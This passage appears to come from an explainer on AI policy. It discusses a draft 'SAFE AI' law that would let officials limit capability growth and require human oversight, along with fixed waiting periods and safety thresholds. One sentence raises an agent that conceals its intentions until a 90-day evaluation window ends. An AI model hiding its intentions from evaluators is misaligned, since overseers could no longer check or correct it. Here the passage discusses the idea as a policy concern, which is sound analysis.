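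The SAFE AI draft would give a slowdown legal force within the United States by letting officials limit the growth of capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read it as letting officials effectively forbid fully automated AI research. Voluntary promises are much easier to abandon than legal limits once a rival appears to be gaining a lead.

A fixed waiting period would help evaluators find faults that a model does not hide, such as the forgotten instructions OpenAI discovered through longer use. It would help less with an agent that conceals its intentions, because the 90 days would end even if nobody had learned how to check it. Amodei's outline also includes safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models. These would hold a company back until it had evidence of safety, as Cohen's ban is meant to do.
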